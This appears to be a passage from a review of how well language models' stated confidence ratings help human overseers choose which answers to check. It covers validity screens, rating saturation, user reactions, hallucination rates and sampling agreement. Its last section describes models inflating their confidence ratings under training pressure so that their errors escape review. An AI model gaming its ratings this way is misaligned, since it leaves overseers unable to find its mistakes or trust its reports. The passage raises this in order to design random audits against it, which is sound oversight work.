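Under the April rules, a model was invalid if L was at least 95%, if F or Fp was at least 50%, or if RBS was above zero. An RBS above zero means that the model withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B were invalid. The correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right averaged −0.20 for these four models and +0.18 for the other 16. In the invented example, this correlation is 0.17.

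Several of these results were wrong, and Cacioli (2026) corrected them in November in *Screen Before You Interpret*. The most dramatic figure was DeepSeek-R1's correlation of −0.80, which suggested that it withdrew its right answers and kept its wrong ones. But R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The software recorded these refusals as answers that R1 had kept and bet on, and the scoring counted them as errors. The automatic grading of the free-text questions was also unreliable. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong across all models, one regrade found that 83 were right, and a stricter one found 73.

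Cacioli dropped the free-text questions, which left 452 questions, and added a requirement that a valid model's decisions measurably track correctness. Under the April rules, a model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed as valid. In simulations of the new rules, such a model passes only 2% to 3% of the time.

The corrected screen classifies one model as invalid and 15 as valid, and it can't classify the other four. DeepSeek-R1 is still invalid, but now because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. This looks like a habit of keeping everything, but the errors are too few to be sure. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, the screen found neither a fixed habit nor any clear link between correctness and their decisions to keep or withdraw answers.

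The screen is hard to use in practice because it needs many wrong answers. Showing that a model keeps nearly all its wrong answers takes at least 35 errors if the model keeps every one, and 139 if it keeps 95% of them. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 35 errors in about 700 questions and 139 in about 2,800. When Cacioli applied the screen to random halves of the 452 questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict as before in at least 90% of the draws.

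A model can also get a valid verdict when its ratings miss many of its errors. The invented example passes easily, even though its ratings leave 60 of its 150 errors unreviewed. In Cacioli's simulations, a model that keeps 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones passes 77% of the time when it makes 40 errors, and 99% of the time when it makes 150.

Cacioli, an independent researcher, did all of this work alone. He set the main thresholds by reasoning about what would make a signal unusable, but chose the later amendments after seeing results from the same 20 models. The verdicts therefore describe those models and don't yet test the method.

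### What the screen finds in percentages

Keeping or withdrawing an answer is a two-way choice, but most overseers collect percentages. Screening percentages requires a cutoff above which a rating counts as high, and the result depends heavily on that cutoff. Cacioli applied several cutoffs to the ratings of 33 models on academic multiple-choice questions. At a cutoff of 50, 24 models were invalid because they hardly ever gave a lower rating. At 90 or 95, where ratings fell on both sides of the cutoff, 28 or 29 were valid. An overseer should therefore screen at the same cutoff that will decide which answers go to review, and should choose it beforehand, because each extra cutoff tried gives useless ratings another chance to pass.

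The confidence ratings' AUROC averaged 0.70 across the 33 models and ranged from 0.50 to 0.81. Twenty of the models also answered a different sample of questions from the same collection, and their AUROCs on the two samples had a correlation of 0.88, so the differences between models were fairly stable. Those differences did not carry over to the format in which models kept or withdrew their answers. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking did badly in that format, but their ratings had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed in that format, but their ratings had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Across the 20 models, the correlation between results in the two formats was −0.07.

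Stated confidence may be less useful to overseers when the model is small. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and all seven failed the screen. Cacioli had registered the methods and predictions in advance, including a prediction that more than 60% of the ratings would be 95 or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%.

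The failures are less informative than the saturation, because the study used the April rules with a cutoff of 50, at which most larger models also fail. To support the screen, the study cited a check against selective prediction, in which a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. In that check, invalid models had an average AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for valid ones. Cacioli no longer treats this as validation and calls the comparison "close to circular". The verdicts and the AUROCs came from largely the same decisions, and for a two-way choice AUROC equals (1 − RBS) / 2.

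The saturated ratings also contained some information, mostly in the few ratings below the top. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and the models' average rating of a question had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli concludes that the models have information that doesn't survive in the ratings, but this correlation comes from the ratings themselves, so some of the information did survive. A reviewer can use the few lower ratings, as with GPT-4o on the nursing exam, but learns almost nothing about the answers with the top rating.

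Asking for one of ten confidence labels did not help. Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly in this format, far fewer than when they gave their confidence as a percentage. The prompt is a likely cause, because it asked the models to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, so many may have replied with only a label.

### How people act on the confidence they see

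An overseer who shows confidence ratings to users relies on those users to check the doubtful answers. Experiments suggest that users notice an AI's confidence, but that it may affect how sure they feel more than how well they check.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was only about half as large, and both effects were small.

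*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's. This can improve the calibration of underconfident people who are less confident than the AI, and of overconfident people who are more confident than it. A model that nearly always gives 95% as its confidence will be above almost everyone, so it would raise users' confidence, which would help underconfident users but worsen the calibration of overconfident ones. When the AI worked as an equal partner, people with poorer calibration also reached less accurate joint decisions, with a correlation of −0.43, though this doesn't prove that the poor calibration caused the errors.

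The way a warning is displayed also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used a large experiment to compare ways of showing that a language model was unsure. When the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors. When it showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, people became less confident in their own final answers. When it showed uncertainty for the relations stated in the answer, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. The last result is a problem for overseers, because the display was meant to show people what to check, and they seem to have used it instead of checking.

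The confidence in these displays may not have come from a model's own rating, so the results apply only partly to stated confidence. But language models' overconfident wording has a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely on it too much, in English and in other languages.

### How often current models guess

If models reliably declined to answer when they didn't know, overseers would have less to review. The best current figures on this come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge in many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, when it doesn't give the correct one.

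Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

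These percentages are easy to misread as shares of all answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out what happens with 100 questions. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
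| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but also several times as many wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Opus gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

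A model can have a high rate without misjudging what it knows. The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then give some wrong answers. But the gap between 11% and 50% is large and could reflect a general tendency to answer, the one response style that can appear when a model is allowed to decline. The test doesn't record stated confidence, so it can't show whether the wrong answers would have had low ratings.

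An overseer also can't assume that the rate will stay the same. It rose by nine points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and in Moon's experiment, one extra line in the prompt made small open models abstain far more often.

### Use the rating, or look elsewhere?

One view is that stated confidence is good enough once an overseer has screened and recalibrated it on the task. The most favorable results come from a small study by Meyer and colleagues on 99 trivia questions. When DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated their confidence along with their answers, the ratings had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The researchers also generated three more answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the original. This count did clearly worse, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, and averaging it with the rating did not reliably improve the results.

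Sampling agreement did badly partly because models repeat their mistakes. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, and in six of these 17 cases all three extra answers matched the wrong one. Agreement is therefore a poor safeguard against consistent errors. With three extra answers, the agreement score can also take only four values, so it produces even more ties than confidence ratings that cluster on a few numbers.

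Seventeen errors are weak evidence for preferring stated confidence in general, though. With ten answers per question instead of three, agreement among the answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, both in Ghosh and colleagues' study and in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's text-only tests.

Some of the evidence that overseers should prefer signals that don't depend on a rating scale is weaker than it looks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities in every instruction-tuned model tested on a hard set of academic questions, with an ECE 0.29 to 0.58 higher. But recalibration can remove most of a gap in ECE, and an overseer choosing which answers to review needs to know which signal better separates correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC.

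A better argument is that a rating may not measure what the overseer wants to know. If ratings mostly reflect a model's readiness to defend its answer, as Kumaran found, they will be least useful for the errors that matter most, the ones the model is ready to defend. Agreement between sampled answers has the same weakness. Probes might avoid it because they are trained on answers already marked correct or incorrect, but their results are mixed. The probe of Gemma 3 4B did far better than the model's own ratings, while the probe of Gemma 4 was only moderately accurate. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

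The remaining option is to use outside checks, such as looking up a source or running code. These are the only option whose errors are independent of the model's, but they usually take the most work. The two views therefore differ mainly about top-rated answers. Low-rated answers are worth following up wherever screening shows that they contain more errors, since getting the ratings takes almost no extra work. A top rating is a weak reason to skip checking, and overseers need some outside check on top-rated answers too where an error would do serious harm.

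Suppose the overseer in the invented example generates three more answers for each of the 600 top-rated ones and reviews every case of disagreement. If this exposed the same share of errors as among the 17 in Meyer and colleagues' study, it would catch about 39 of the 60 errors. It would probably catch fewer, because a model is more likely to repeat errors that it rates with high confidence.

Anyone who relies on the ratings should keep the wording of the question fixed. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, the ratings for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. With 99 questions, that is four to nine answers, about as many as the errors a reviewer would be looking for.

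The answers used for screening and recalibration also need careful marking. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet were right. If an answer key wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, answers that a perfectly calibrated model rates at 95 will be marked right only about 90% of the time. This error looks exactly like overconfidence, and recalibration would carry it into every later rating.

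### When the rating decides who gets reviewed

A model's confidence ratings may change once they have consequences for the model. Suppose reviewers check only answers below the top rating, and training penalises the model for every error they find. Top-rated answers would never be penalised, so training would push all the ratings to the top, regardless of how likely the answers were to be correct. The ratings would then be useless, and reviewers would have no answers left to check.

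Something similar happened when Leng and colleagues trained a model with a reward model that gave higher scores to responses with high confidence ratings. The trained model's ratings rose almost to the maximum and became nearly useless. The pressure came from a biased reward model, not from reviewers. None of the training experiments described earlier used the results of reviews, so they don't show how quickly ratings would shift in a working review system.

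People can learn to get past such checks too. *Before You Interpret the Profile* cites research on forensic assessments in which preparing for the test changed people's scores on the scales meant to detect whether they were hiding problems.

The overseer can remove the incentive by choosing training answers at random, regardless of their rating, and applying the Brier penalty to them. The model then does best by stating its true confidence. Random checks are needed even without training, because reviewers who look only at low-rated answers never find out how often the top-rated ones are wrong. In the invented example, checking 100 of the 600 top-rated answers would turn up about 10 errors, for an estimated error rate of 10%, give or take 6 points.
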